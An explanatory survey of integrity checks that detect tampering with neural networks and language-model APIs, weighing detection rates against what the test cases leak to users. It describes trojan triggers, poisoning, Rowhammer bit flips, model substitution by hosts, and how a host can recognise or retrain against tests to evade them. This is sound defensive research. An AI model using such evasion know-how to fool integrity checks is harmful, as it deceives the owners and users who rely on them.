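# How integrity checks on neural networks can leak the model they check

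## Who checks a neural network, and what the owner wants to hide

An integrity check on a neural network tests whether the model now running is the one originally supplied. Suppose a firm builds a scanner that examines photographs of skin lesions. It licenses an image classifier from another company and installs it as a sealed component. The component takes in a photograph and returns a verdict of "benign" or "malignant", but the firm never sees the numbers that produce the verdict. After two years, several software updates and one outside repair, the firm wants to know whether anyone has changed those numbers. It cannot open the component to look. The classifier's maker could help, but it sealed the product so that customers could not copy it.

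*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025), which proposes checking small devices by their power use, describes licences of this kind and gives medical devices as one example of the hardware at risk. By March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,400 AI devices, most of them in radiology, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The law firm Hunton summarised the agency's January 2025 draft guidance in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The threats listed in the guidance include malicious changes to training data, a form of the tampering that worries the scanner firm, and theft of the model, which worries its supplier.

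### Owner, user and host

The owner trained the model or holds the rights to it, and knows what is inside. The user licenses the model or sends it queries. The host runs the model on its own machines, as a cloud provider does. The scanner firm is a user with no host, because it runs the classifier on its own device. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) adds an agent, a broker who sells access to a model but cannot see inside it. When checking the model, the agent is in the same position as a user.

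These parties meet in two settings, and what a check gives away depends on which one applies.

An owner may want to test its own model on someone else's servers. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a procedure for this. The owner keeps a reference copy of the model and uses it to compute a few inputs whose outputs change when the model's parameters change. It records the correct outputs and uploads the model. Later it sends those inputs through the ordinary query interface and compares the answers. The inputs have to look like everyday traffic, because a host that recognised a test could answer it from a clean copy. Even if the host did recognise the tests, they could teach it little about the model, because it already stores the whole model.

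In the second setting, a user tests a model that belongs to somebody else. In *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019), the vendor computes a set of inputs, records the outputs, and ships both with the sealed model. The user runs the inputs and looks for any mismatch. Luo and colleagues encrypt the package so that nobody can alter it on the way, but the user still needs usable inputs to run the test. The owner therefore gives the test cases (inputs paired with the unaltered model's outputs) to the party it is hiding the model from. The same holds for users of a hosted model. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, an independent server sells each user a small set of test cases to use once.

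### What the sealed component contains

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole layer, with inputs x, weights W and biases b, the output is

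h = max(0, Wx + b).

Take a unit with weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. If it receives 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the unit outputs zero. If a tamperer changes the weight 0.5 to 0.6, the sum becomes −0.8 and the output is still zero, so this input cannot reveal the change. If the unit receives 2 and 0.1 instead, the sum is 1.7, and the same tampering raises it to 1.9.

The gradient measures this difference. It is the rate at which an output changes when one number in the network changes slightly. For the weight 0.5, it is zero with the first input and 2 with the second. The training program also uses gradients. It measures the network's error on labelled examples, computes the gradient of that error for every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A test designer can instead keep the weights fixed and search for inputs with large gradients.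 Computing gradients exactly requires the weights, which is the main reason the owner usually designs the tests.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Scores of 2 for "malignant" and 1 for "benign" become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Images with equal scores get a probability of one half for each class, and these images make up the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that changing a model moves this boundary, so some images near it switch labels. An image far from the boundary may keep its label even after heavy tampering with the model.

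### How much each party can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Work on integrity checks uses the terms more narrowly, with white-box access meaning seeing the network's weights and structure, and black-box access meaning sending inputs and reading outputs.

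Black-box access comes in degrees. He and colleagues distinguish a model that returns a probability for every class, one that returns its few best labels in order, and one that returns only its top label. The last, called label-only access, is the hardest for a checker, because a change that moves "malignant" from 0.73 to 0.61 shows up in the probabilities but not in the label. Owners have reason to like label-only access because, as Chen and Fan (2022) point out in *SEEK*, class labels carry the least information of any output a service might return, which makes them the safest choice against copying.

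### What a check has to catch

To plant a trojan, an attacker adjusts some of a model's weights so that it behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In one example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition network identifies everyone correctly except people wearing a particular pair of glasses, all of whom it labels as the same man. Anyone wearing the glasses can then pass an access control as him. The user does not know the trigger, so checking the model's labels on ordinary photographs will almost certainly not reveal the trojan.

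Poisoning, in this literature, usually means further training on malicious examples. He et al. reproduced such an attack on a traffic-sign classifier that was originally 95.6% accurate. After one round of poisoned training, it misread 98.6% of stop signs. After a second, targeted version of the attack, it read 87.3% of stop signs as a speed limit of 100. NIST also uses the term for attacks during the original training. An integrity check can't detect those, because it compares the running model with the one supplied, and a model that was already poisoned on delivery passes.

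An attacker can also alter weights without touching the model file. Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges, and repeatedly reading the same rows can disturb neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor and used the flips to damage networks loaded there. One flip can be enough, because in the common 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Earlier work cited by *GPUHammer* found that a single flip of this kind could cut accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. *ROBBIN* (2026) deals with a less noticeable attack, in which bit flips plant a trojan while the model is running. The attacker has to tailor the trojan to the individual machine, because memory chips differ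 in which bits flip and in which direction.

The fourth alteration comes from the host itself, which can save money by running a smaller model than it promised or by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization). He et al. cite a method that shrinks a well-known image network 49-fold while losing 0.33 percentage points of accuracy, a drop customers would hardly notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that the incentive is stronger with language models, because large models are expensive to serve and users want quick replies.

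There is decent evidence that such substitution happens. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, chosen partly for their popularity, and 11 failed an identity test. One Google model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through the official service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed test supports a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it.

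Honest hosts also change how a model answers, for instance through their own default instructions or randomness settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these differences before looking for individual answers that the promised model would be unlikely to write. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of the 16 combinations tested, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a host that swapped out a tenth of its answers, using 200 requests. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught essentially nothing. The method also requires the auditor to run the promised model locally, which is possible when anyone can download the weights, as with Llama, but impossible in the scanner firm's case.

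Ordinary quality testing is a poor substitute for an integrity check. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, found that quantized versions of several open models still passed standard safety tests, and argued that compression mainly damages long, open-ended answers, which those tests do not sample. The finding on whether heavier compression made the models more biased is less certain, because it depended on which model scored the answers. The argument that an evaluation holds only for the exact version tested does not depend on that finding.

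### Why comparing hashes fails

The standard solution for ordinary files is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. In practice, changing even one bit of the file changes the string. The publisher announces the correct string, and the recipient recomputes it from the file and checks that the two match.

The scanner firm cannot hash the weights because it cannot read them. Luo and colleagues give this as their reason for using test inputs. The firm might be able to hash the whole sealed package, but that would check only the stored file. Bit flips like those in *GPUHammer* change the copy in working memory and leave the file unchanged.

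A host poses a different problem. The owner knows the right hash but has to rely on the host to report the hash of whatever is running. A dishonest host can report the hash of the original. It can even keep the original file and return it on request while serving customers a compressed version, as He and colleagues note. The hash alone isn't linked to the computation that produces the answers. Some protected processors aim to provide that link. Without it, the only evidence a remote customer can collect for itself is the answers.

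### What the owner is afraid of losing

Model extraction means rebuilding a model's weights, structure or behaviour from its answers or from physical traces such as power use. Cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) points out that it threatens models on devices as much as cloud services, and gives the image models in smartphones as an example. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible goals of extraction into grades that later papers have largely kept.

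Exact extraction means recovering every weight. This is impossible for ReLU networks from answers alone, because many different sets of weights give identical behaviour. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into one unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every answer unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. However, Chen and Fan show that exact extraction becomes feasible against certain encrypted services that let the customer tamper with intermediate steps of the calculation.

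The next grade down is functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. In fidelity extraction, the copy has to match the original only on some range of inputs, such as realistic skin photographs, but it has to match the mistakes too. If the licensed classifier takes a certain harmless mole for a melanoma, the copy should do the same. In task-accuracy extraction, the copy only has to be right about as often as the original, and may be wrong about different moles.

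Which grade matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a product without paying to develop it, so an accurate copy is enough. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a stand-in to practice attacks on, so the copy must fail where the original fails. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of illegally extracting the capabilities of its Claude models on an industrial scale to improve their own, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). The alleged extraction is closer to copying task accuracy than to recovering weights.

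The stricter grades of extraction can require very many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks for which functionally equivalent extraction takes on the order of 256ᵏ queries when the inputs are 8-bit pixels and the layer has 3k units. With only 12 units, that is more than four billion queries. These networks are worst cases built for a proof, so an owner cannot assume that a network trained on real photographs is nearly as hard to copy.

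A good test case for catching tampering is an input whose answer depends closely on the model's weights, but that dependence may also help someone copy the model. In a licensing deal, the owner has to compute the test cases and give them to a customer who can query the model at will. Paul and Zuzak expect some owners to refuse to supply any, and the scanner firm would then have to trust a component it cannot check.

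## Test cases chosen to exercise the weights

A tamperer can change any weight in a network, but a single input exercises only some of the weights. A user who runs a handful of random inputs therefore leaves much of the network unchecked. In 2019, Luo and colleagues recorded which weights each input exercises and chose a set of inputs that together cover nearly all the weights. In 2018, He and colleagues had instead looked for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change.

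### Counting the weights a test reaches

In Luo and colleagues' definition, an input activates a weight if the gradient of the network's output with respect to that weight is not zero. In the unit described earlier, the inputs 2 and 1 activate neither weight, while the inputs 2 and 0.1 activate both, as long as the later layers pass the unit's output on. If Pᵢ is the set of weights that test i activates, the coverage of n tests is

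coverage = |P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ| / (total number of weights).

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as tanh, whose gradient approaches zero without reaching it. For these networks, Luo and colleagues count a weight as exercised only when its gradient exceeds a small threshold.

Earlier methods for testing neural-network hardware measured coverage by counting units instead of weights, so they could leave weights untested. Suppose one test activates a unit in the third layer and another activates a unit in the fourth, but no test activates both. Both units count as covered, yet the weight between them hasn't been tested. An attacker can change that weight without affecting any answer in the test set.

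Activation is a weak condition, however. A non-zero gradient means that a small change to the weight changes the output, but perhaps only in the sixth decimal place, which is too little to change a label. Luo and colleagues count a detection whenever a test's output changes, but they do not specify whether the outputs are labels or probabilities, so it is hard to say how well their results would carry over to a component that returns only labels.

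### From training images to synthetic ones

Luo and colleagues tried the method on two small classifiers, one for the handwritten digits in the public MNIST dataset and one that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. An average training image activates 46% of the weights in the digit network and 36% in the photograph network, while an image of random noise activates only 13% and 12%. They argue that training uses most of the weights to fit the training images, so those images activate more of the network than any other input.

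The owner therefore starts by choosing tests greedily from the training set. The first test is the image that activates the most weights, and each later test is the image that activates the most weights not yet covered, up to a fixed number of tests. On the photograph network, ten images chosen this way cover about 78% of the weights and twenty cover 82%. Going from twenty images to 10,000 adds only four percentage points. About 8% of the weights stay inactive even on the whole training set.

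To reach the remaining weights, the owner makes new images. It starts with one blank image per class, with every pixel at zero. For each image x and its assigned class y, it computes the loss J, which measures how far the network's answer is from y, and moves the pixels in the direction that reduces the loss:

x ← x − η ∇ₓJ(x, y, θ),

where θ stands for the weights and η is the step size. Ordinary training takes the same kind of step but adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. After a set number of steps, the network assigns each image to its intended class, and the owner adds the whole batch to the test set.

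Luo and colleagues say they run this procedure on the part of the network whose weights no earlier test has activated. Their printed algorithm omits this restriction, but the method seems to need it. Without it, each batch would start from the same blank images, follow the same gradients and produce the same test images.

Synthetic images cover less than real ones at first (66% with ten tests) but keep adding coverage until it is close to 100%. So the owner starts with training images and switches to synthetic ones once they add more coverage per test. Thirty tests made this way cover 92% of the photograph network, about as much as the entire training set does, while thirty training images alone cover 84%.

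For the detection experiments, Luo and colleagues altered each network 10,000 times in each of three ways. The results for the photograph network also include tests chosen to cover units:

| Number of tests | Chosen to cover | One large change | Many small changes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | units | 42.2% | 53.1% | 40.3% |
| 10 | weights | 81.0% | 82.1% | 79.6% |
| 30 | units | 69.2% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
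| 30 | weights | 92.2% | 93.9% | 90.8% |
| 50 | units | 82.8% | 90.7% | 82.6% |
| 50 | weights | 95.7% | 97.3% | 95.2% |

The share of alterations detected stays close to the share of weights covered. Thirty tests cover 92% of the weights and detect 91% to 94% of the alterations, so coverage seems a reasonable guide to how well a test set will do, at least on networks this size. Even with fifty tests, the user misses roughly one alteration in twenty or thirty.

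### What the scanner firm would receive

Luo and colleagues set out to let vendors supply tests without revealing a model's parameters, but did not measure what the tests themselves reveal. The expected outputs add little, because the scanner firm could get them by running the inputs through its own component, but the firm could not have chosen those inputs itself.

Some of those inputs are real training examples. That did no harm in the experiments, because anyone can download MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a lesion classifier's training images are photographs of patients, and its owner may have no right to share them. Even if the photographs had no names attached, the firm would learn which images the owner had trained on. The owner could probably avoid this by choosing similar photographs that it had kept out of training. I expect these would cover nearly as much, but Luo and colleagues did not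 try it. They did test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, which ranked second, behind the training images and ahead of noise.

The synthetic inputs raise a different worry, because the owner makes them much as an attacker performs model inversion. The attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct features of its training data, such as the face that belongs to a name in a face-recognition system. In a common version, the attacker holds the weights fixed, picks a class, and adjusts an image until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence, which produces an image that represents the class.

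How much such a portrait reveals depends on the class. "The digit zero" covers many people's handwriting, and the synthetic zero that Luo and colleagues print contains a circle, which reveals nothing about any one writer. In a face-recognition network, each class is a single person, so a portrait might resemble that person. "Malignant" covers many patients, so its portrait would more likely show the colours and outlines that the network associates with melanoma, which could interest a competitor without identifying a patient.

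The two procedures are similar, but that does not prove that the tests leak as much as an attack would. Luo and colleagues print synthetic images only for digits. They compare them with training images of the same digits and point out shared features, but do not test whether a synthetic image reveals any particular training example. Later batches also come from a partial network, so they may look less like the class than images made from all the weights. However, He and colleagues describe a trojan attack in which the attacker reconstructs training data from the model and retrains on it, without having the original data. Images computed from weights can therefore replace training data in at least one practical use. An owner can avoid the risk by leaving out the synthetic tests, but coverage then stops at about 92%, however many images the owner supplies.

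### Inputs that magnify a change

He, Zhang and Lee refined their preprint's method in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They look for "sensitive samples", inputs for which the model's output changes as much as possible when someone alters the weights.

Write fᵢ(W, x) for the network's i-th output, given weights W and input x. A tamperer adds some unknown change Δ to the weights. For small changes, the output moves by approximately the gradient times the change:

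fᵢ(W + Δ, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ gᵢ · Δ,

where gᵢ lists the gradient of output i with respect to each weight. The owner would like to maximise the sum of the squares of these movements but does not know Δ. He and colleagues therefore maximise the part that the owner can compute, the squared length of the gradients:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖².

This substitution needs some justification, because gᵢ · Δ depends on direction as well as length. A tamperer who moves the weights at right angles to gᵢ has almost no effect on that output, however long gᵢ is. But if Δ has length ρ and points in a random direction among n weights, the average of (gᵢ · Δ)² is ρ²‖gᵢ‖²/n, so longer gradients mean larger movements on average. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assumption to prove a lower bound on the average output shift that increases with the input's sensitivity. Someone planting a trojan does not choose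 a random direction, so the argument supports the method but does not guarantee that it will detect any particular attack.

The owner begins with a natural image v₀ and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase S, clipping them to the valid range of 0 to 255. The process stops when the image has moved a set distance ε from v₀, or after 1,000 steps. Each sample took 3.2 seconds on a single graphics card. The limit ε keeps the image looking ordinary, so that a host will not recognise it as a test. The scanner firm runs its own component, so it has less need to disguise its test images.

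He and colleagues computed S only for the weights in the last layer. With two classes, a little algebra on the softmax formula then gives

S(x) = 4p²(1 − p)² ‖h‖²,

where p is the probability of one class and h is the list of numbers entering the last layer. The search can raise S by making h larger or by bringing the two classes closer to a tie. The factor in front of ‖h‖² is 0.25 at an exact tie, about 0.16 when p is 0.73, and 0.0004 when p is 0.99. Sensitive samples therefore have something in common with boundary points, which later methods seek directly.

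One sample is often not enough. If a unit feeding the last layer outputs zero, the gradient for every weight leaving that unit is also zero, and small changes to those weights have no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate several hundred samples and select from them greedily, at each step adding the one that activates the most units not yet covered. Luo and colleagues' objection to counting units matters little here, because each last-layer weight runs from one unit straight to a class score. In one example from the preprint, ten samples activated 3,296 of the 4,096 units in a face-recognition network. Small changes to weights leaving the other 800 would not have affected the answer for any of the ten samples.

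### Detection with fewer than ten queries

He and colleagues tested the samples against the trojan, the two poisoned traffic-sign models and a compressed image classifier. They used only the top label for each sample and counted a detection if at least one label differed from the original model's. With one sample, they missed 5.9% of trojan cases, 12.3% and 2.2% of the two sets of poisoning cases, and 48.9% of compression cases. With three samples, they missed 0.01% or less of the trojan and poisoning cases. They needed eight samples to reduce the miss rate for compression to 0.04%, which is the basis for the paper's main claim of more than 99.95% detection with fewer than ten queries.

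The compression figure is less reliable than the others. The 0.04% miss rate reported for eight samples is hard to reconcile with a second set of results in the same paper, where it took eighteen samples to reduce missed compression cases to 0.1%. By either count, the samples did much better than ordinary images, since the second set of results required 189 of those. When the model returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sample detected every case of compression, according to the preprint.

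Targeting only the last layer rests on the claim that all existing attacks changed it, but the memory faults described earlier can strike any layer. Changes to earlier layers still alter h, and the compression experiment is somewhat encouraging because compression affected the whole network. The preprint also reports detecting over 95% of cases in which random noise altered 1% of the weights, but that network had only one layer, so the result isn't evidence about deeper networks. In *ESF*, Bai and colleagues prove that raising one layer's sensitivity also raises the others', and they observed the same pattern in a small language model. Their proof assumes that the slope of the unit's fixed function is never zero, which is false for ReLU.

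He et al. consider an owner who tests its own model on a host's servers, where leakage matters little because the host already has the weights. The host can also compute sensitive samples itself, so He et al. tested an attacker who retrained the tampered model on its own sensitive samples to try to make the owner's samples useless. The retraining instead made the tampering easier to detect. With one sample, the owner's rate of missed cases fell from 12.3% to 4.8% for one poisoning attack and from 2.2% to 0.02% for the other.

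Leakage becomes a concern once the samples go to a user, who does not have the weights. The search can start from any natural image, so the owner can avoid handing over training data. It should not start from a private image, because the finished sample looks almost identical to the original. Each sample still contains small adjustments calculated from the secret weights, and how much those reveal is a separate question. According to the preprint, the owner must make new samples whenever it updates the model, because the check cannot distinguish an update from an attack. A licensed user would therefore collect a new set with every version.

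### Later versions and a less flattering test

*Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) replaced the step-by-step search for sensitive samples with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The owner describes the network and the desired property in the solver's language, and can ask for an input that would expose a particular type of attack. Solvers are slow on problems of this kind, so the method divides the possible inputs into regions and searches them on a schedule that will eventually cover them all.

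The original method looks weaker in a recent comparison than in its first results. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested it on three image-classifier designs and three datasets, with thirty altered models for each combination. The alterations included backdoors, bit flips, quantization and further training of the last layer. The label of a sensitive sample changed 13% of the time, against 7% for an ordinary image and between 21% and 49% for four newer kinds of test. If each sample had an independent 13% chance, ten of them would detect about three quarters of the altered models, far short of 99.95%. Ten randomly drawn samples would detect even fewer, because some alterations change hardly any labels, although choosing the samples greedily might recover part of the loss. Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest host can learn to recognise such tests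 and answer them from an unaltered copy of the model.

The method needed larger changes to work on language models, which usually pick each word or word fragment (a token) partly at random, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same prompt. For each test prompt, Bai and colleagues record the fifty likeliest first tokens and raise an alarm if the reply starts with anything else. They also maximise the length of h directly, which cuts the time to generate a prompt by about 70% on average. On five open models with up to eight billion weights, five prompts detected at least 99.2% of cases of further training, planted backdoors and compression, while a single prompt detected as few as 43.4%. The original method promised no false alarms, but in this version five prompts wrongly flagged an unaltered model 2.8% of the time when the model sampled from a wider range of tokens than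 the owner had recorded.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, look for prompts where the unaltered model is nearly certain of its next token but that certainty is sensitive to changes in the weights. On a small model retrained with poisoned data, one such prompt detected 42% to 89% of cases, depending on how the attacker had retrained it. He and colleagues' method, adapted to treat the likeliest token as a class label, detected 12% to 15%, and unoptimised prompts detected 14% to 24%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because the unoptimised prompts used Hu and colleagues' own statistical test. Hu and colleagues' prompts start from random tokens, so an owner worried about its data can make them without using any training text.

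Researchers also began to propose that owners share their tests. In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) have the owner compute the samples and give them to a trusted third party, which passes them on to anyone who wants to check the model. Both papers on language models adopt the same arrangement. They treat leaks mainly as a risk that a dishonest host will obtain the tests. In *ESF*, Bai and colleagues gave half of their 500 prompts to a simulated attacker, who altered the model while trying to preserve its answers to those prompts. A single leaked prompt eventually detected nothing, while the prompts the attacker had not seen remained almost as effective as before. The experiment measured how well a host could evade the check, but not what a customer could learn about the weights from the same 250 prompts.

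## Test cases placed near the decision boundary

The sensitive samples of He and colleagues work partly because they bring two classes close to a tie. Other methods search directly for inputs where two classes tie, which is a simpler goal, and some can find them without access to the weights.

### How a small change flips a label

Suppose the lesion classifier used only two measurements of each mole, its width w and its outline irregularity r, and returned "malignant" whenever w + r exceeded 10. With w on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, the decision boundary is a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The classifier labels moles above the line malignant and moles below it benign.

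A tamperer now raises the weight on width from 1 to 1.1. The line still starts at 10 on the vertical axis, but it meets the horizontal axis at about 9.1. Four moles respond as follows:

| Width, irregularity | Sum before | Sum after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.8 | 9.8 | 10.3 | benign, then malignant |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4.2 | benign both times |
| 5, 5.2 | 10.2 | 10.7 | malignant both times |
| 0.1, 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.91 | benign both times |

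Only the first mole reveals the tampering. The second is too far from the line. The third is as close as the first but on the other side, so it would have revealed the opposite change. With a weight of 0.9, its sum falls to 9.7 and its label changes to benign. The fourth is the closest to the line, but it sits near the end of the line that hardly moved. Therefore, a checker who doesn't know what the tamperer did needs test points on both sides of the boundary, spread along its length. In a real image classifier there is one dimension per pixel and the boundary is a curved surface, but the same reasoning applies.

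Owners also use points near the boundary to show that someone has stolen a model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) is based on the idea that a classifier's boundary identifies it uniquely, so it compares a suspect model's labels near that boundary with the original's. A thief may have compressed or retrained the copy, which would change the labels of points on the boundary itself, so *IPGuard* uses points slightly farther away. An integrity check needs the points on the boundary, because it has to detect such changes.

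### Edge-points

*AID* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) introduced test cases called edge-points for models that return only their top label. Bai and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, explain that the method looks for inputs that give every class the same score. For C classes with scores zᵢ and average score z̄, it minimises the variance

(1/C) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)².

When the variance is zero, softmax gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The checker compares the model's top label for each edge-point with the recorded label. With at most four edge-points, *AID* detected eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, and raised no false alarms.

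A rough calculation makes such a small number plausible. If tampering randomly raises or lowers C tied scores, each class is equally likely to end up with the highest score, so the label stays the same with probability 1/C. With ten classes, one edge-point would catch 90% of alterations, and four independent ones would miss about one in 10,000. Real edge-points should do somewhat worse, because their scores aren't exactly tied and slight tampering may not overcome the gap. The scanner firm's classifier has only two classes, so each point would catch about half of all alterations. The firm would need seven points to catch more than 99%, or fewer if the owner placed them in pairs on either side of the boundary.

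The lack of false alarms is less surprising, since an unaltered classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time. But a processor that rounds the sums differently could also change the label of a nearly tied image. An owner would be wise to try the tests on the user's type of hardware before shipping them.

### PublicCheck and its trusted server

Wang and colleagues wanted an unlimited supply of tests that a broker could commission without seeing the weights. Their method, PublicCheck, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a code, a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Changing part of the code alters a feature such as texture or colour across the rebuilt image.

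To make a test, a server encodes a reference image and looks for the smallest change, μ, to the code that gives the rebuilt image a different label. The server then draws new changes from a normal distribution centred on μ with spread σ, applies each one to the code, and decodes the result. Some of the resulting images fall just short of the decision boundary and others just beyond it. The server discards any that look too unlike ordinary images of their class, picks one of the rest at random, and records the original model's label for it.

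The server can find μ without gradients. It tries random changes, observes which ones bring the competing classes closer together, and concentrates its next guesses in that direction. This lets it work with a sealed program or a model that has no gradients. The published search uses class probabilities, so the server needs more than labels to make the tests, but users need only labels to run them.

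Tests made with a smaller spread lie closer to the boundary, and fewer of them are needed. The average detection rates were:

| Spread σ | 1 test | 2 tests | 5 tests | 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 100% |

At the default spread of 0.05, five tests were enough to detect every altered model, though seven were needed when all the reference images came from a single class. There were no false alarms. The alterations were three kinds of backdoor and a form of compression that removed 15% to 24% of the weights. Randomly chosen natural images detected only 10% to 20% of the backdoored models.

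Wang and colleagues report that two tests catch about 95% of alterations, which is hard to explain. If a single random test catches 59%, two independent ones can catch at most 83%. Perhaps the two tests tended to fall on opposite sides of the boundary, but the paper describes the selection as random. Later comparisons by other groups, described below, were less favourable to the method.

Each test can be used only once, because a host that has already seen it can store the correct answer and return it next time. The server therefore has to keep making new tests, which takes a graphics card about two seconds each for small images and nine for photographs of faces. The researchers also simulated a host that had collected thousands of old tests and trained its altered model to answer them correctly. This made fewer than 2% of new tests ineffective.

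The developer must place a great deal of trust in the third party that runs the server. The developer sends it the licensed model and an encrypted sample of training data, which the server decrypts to train the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues used 20% of their data for this, although 5% gave similar detection rates with poorer images. The broker and the users never see the weights or the sample, but the third party holds both. Because the method only queries the model, the developer could presumably send a sealed copy that hides the weights. The data can't be hidden this way because the autoencoder has to learn from readable images, which for a lesion classifier would be photographs of patients.

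Bai and colleagues argue that making tests without access to the weights has little practical benefit, because the model's owner can make the tests itself. They add that a model queried from outside may already have been altered, and its wrong answers would then become the reference. Their arrangement also discloses less than PublicCheck does, because the third party receives only the finished images.

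### Points where several classes meet

On a map of three countries, a town on an ordinary stretch of border can change hands in only one way, while a town at the point where all three meet can pass to either neighbour. The 2024 method of Bai and colleagues places tests at such meeting points. The owner starts with a natural image, picks the K classes that the model finds most likely for it, and makes small changes to the pixels to increase

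−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs only over the chosen classes. This pushes their probabilities towards equality. Unlike *AID*, the owner can choose K, so it can spread the tests over many different meeting points instead of requiring every class to tie.

The paper's proof that sensitivity grows with K is weaker than it looks. It measures sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering, which is generally above zero even if nothing has changed. Under the paper's assumption that tampering shifts the boundary equally in all directions, this measure reduces to the entropy of the original model's probabilities. The proof therefore shows that a ten-way tie is more uncertain than a two-way tie, but not that it reveals more tampering. The simple argument about which tied class ends up with the highest probability is a better reason to expect larger ties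 to reveal more tampering, and the experiments support it.

The clearest example is an attack designed to change the model's answer to a chosen image while altering the model as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a single test caught 35.7% of these cases when two classes tied and 65.2%, more than twice PublicCheck's rate, when all ten did. With enough classes tied, five tests caught every case of the six kinds of tampering tried on three datasets, while PublicCheck and sensitive samples missed some. Making a test took a fraction of a second for a small network and about eight seconds for an image model with more than 300 million weights.

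A successor, *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025), looks for places where the boundary is steep. According to Hoque and colleagues, it makes the highest class scores both equal and large. Large scores usually require large inputs to the last layer, so a given change to that layer's weights moves the scores further. The method thus seems to combine the near-tie with the other property of sensitive samples, a strong response to weight changes.

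Hoque and colleagues found that the label of a PublicCheck test changed in about 29% of trials, compared with 46% for the 2024 multi-class tests and 49% for *SDBF*. At 29% each, five independent tests would detect at most 82% of altered models. The newer methods are clearly better, but each of their tests still missed about half of the alterations. Hoque and colleagues also showed that more sensitive tests are easier to distinguish from ordinary inputs, which matters more to an owner checking a dishonest host than to the scanner firm.

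### Ties in language models

Ties are a problem in language models because their output is random. If two tokens are equally likely, the unaltered model will sometimes write one and sometimes the other, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model was altered. When Hu and colleagues adapted PublicCheck by treating the most likely token as a label, a single test detected only 11% to 14% of poisoned models, and the randomness also caused false alarms.

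Their own method avoids ties. It searches for a prompt x that maximises

‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x),

where H is the entropy of the next token, the gradient is taken with respect to the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Low entropy makes the unaltered model's answer nearly certain, and a steep gradient makes that certainty easy to disturb. Both terms matter. On one small model that an attacker had fully retrained with poisoned data, a prompt chosen only for steepness detected 64% of cases and one chosen only for certainty 43%, while a prompt chosen for both detected 89%.

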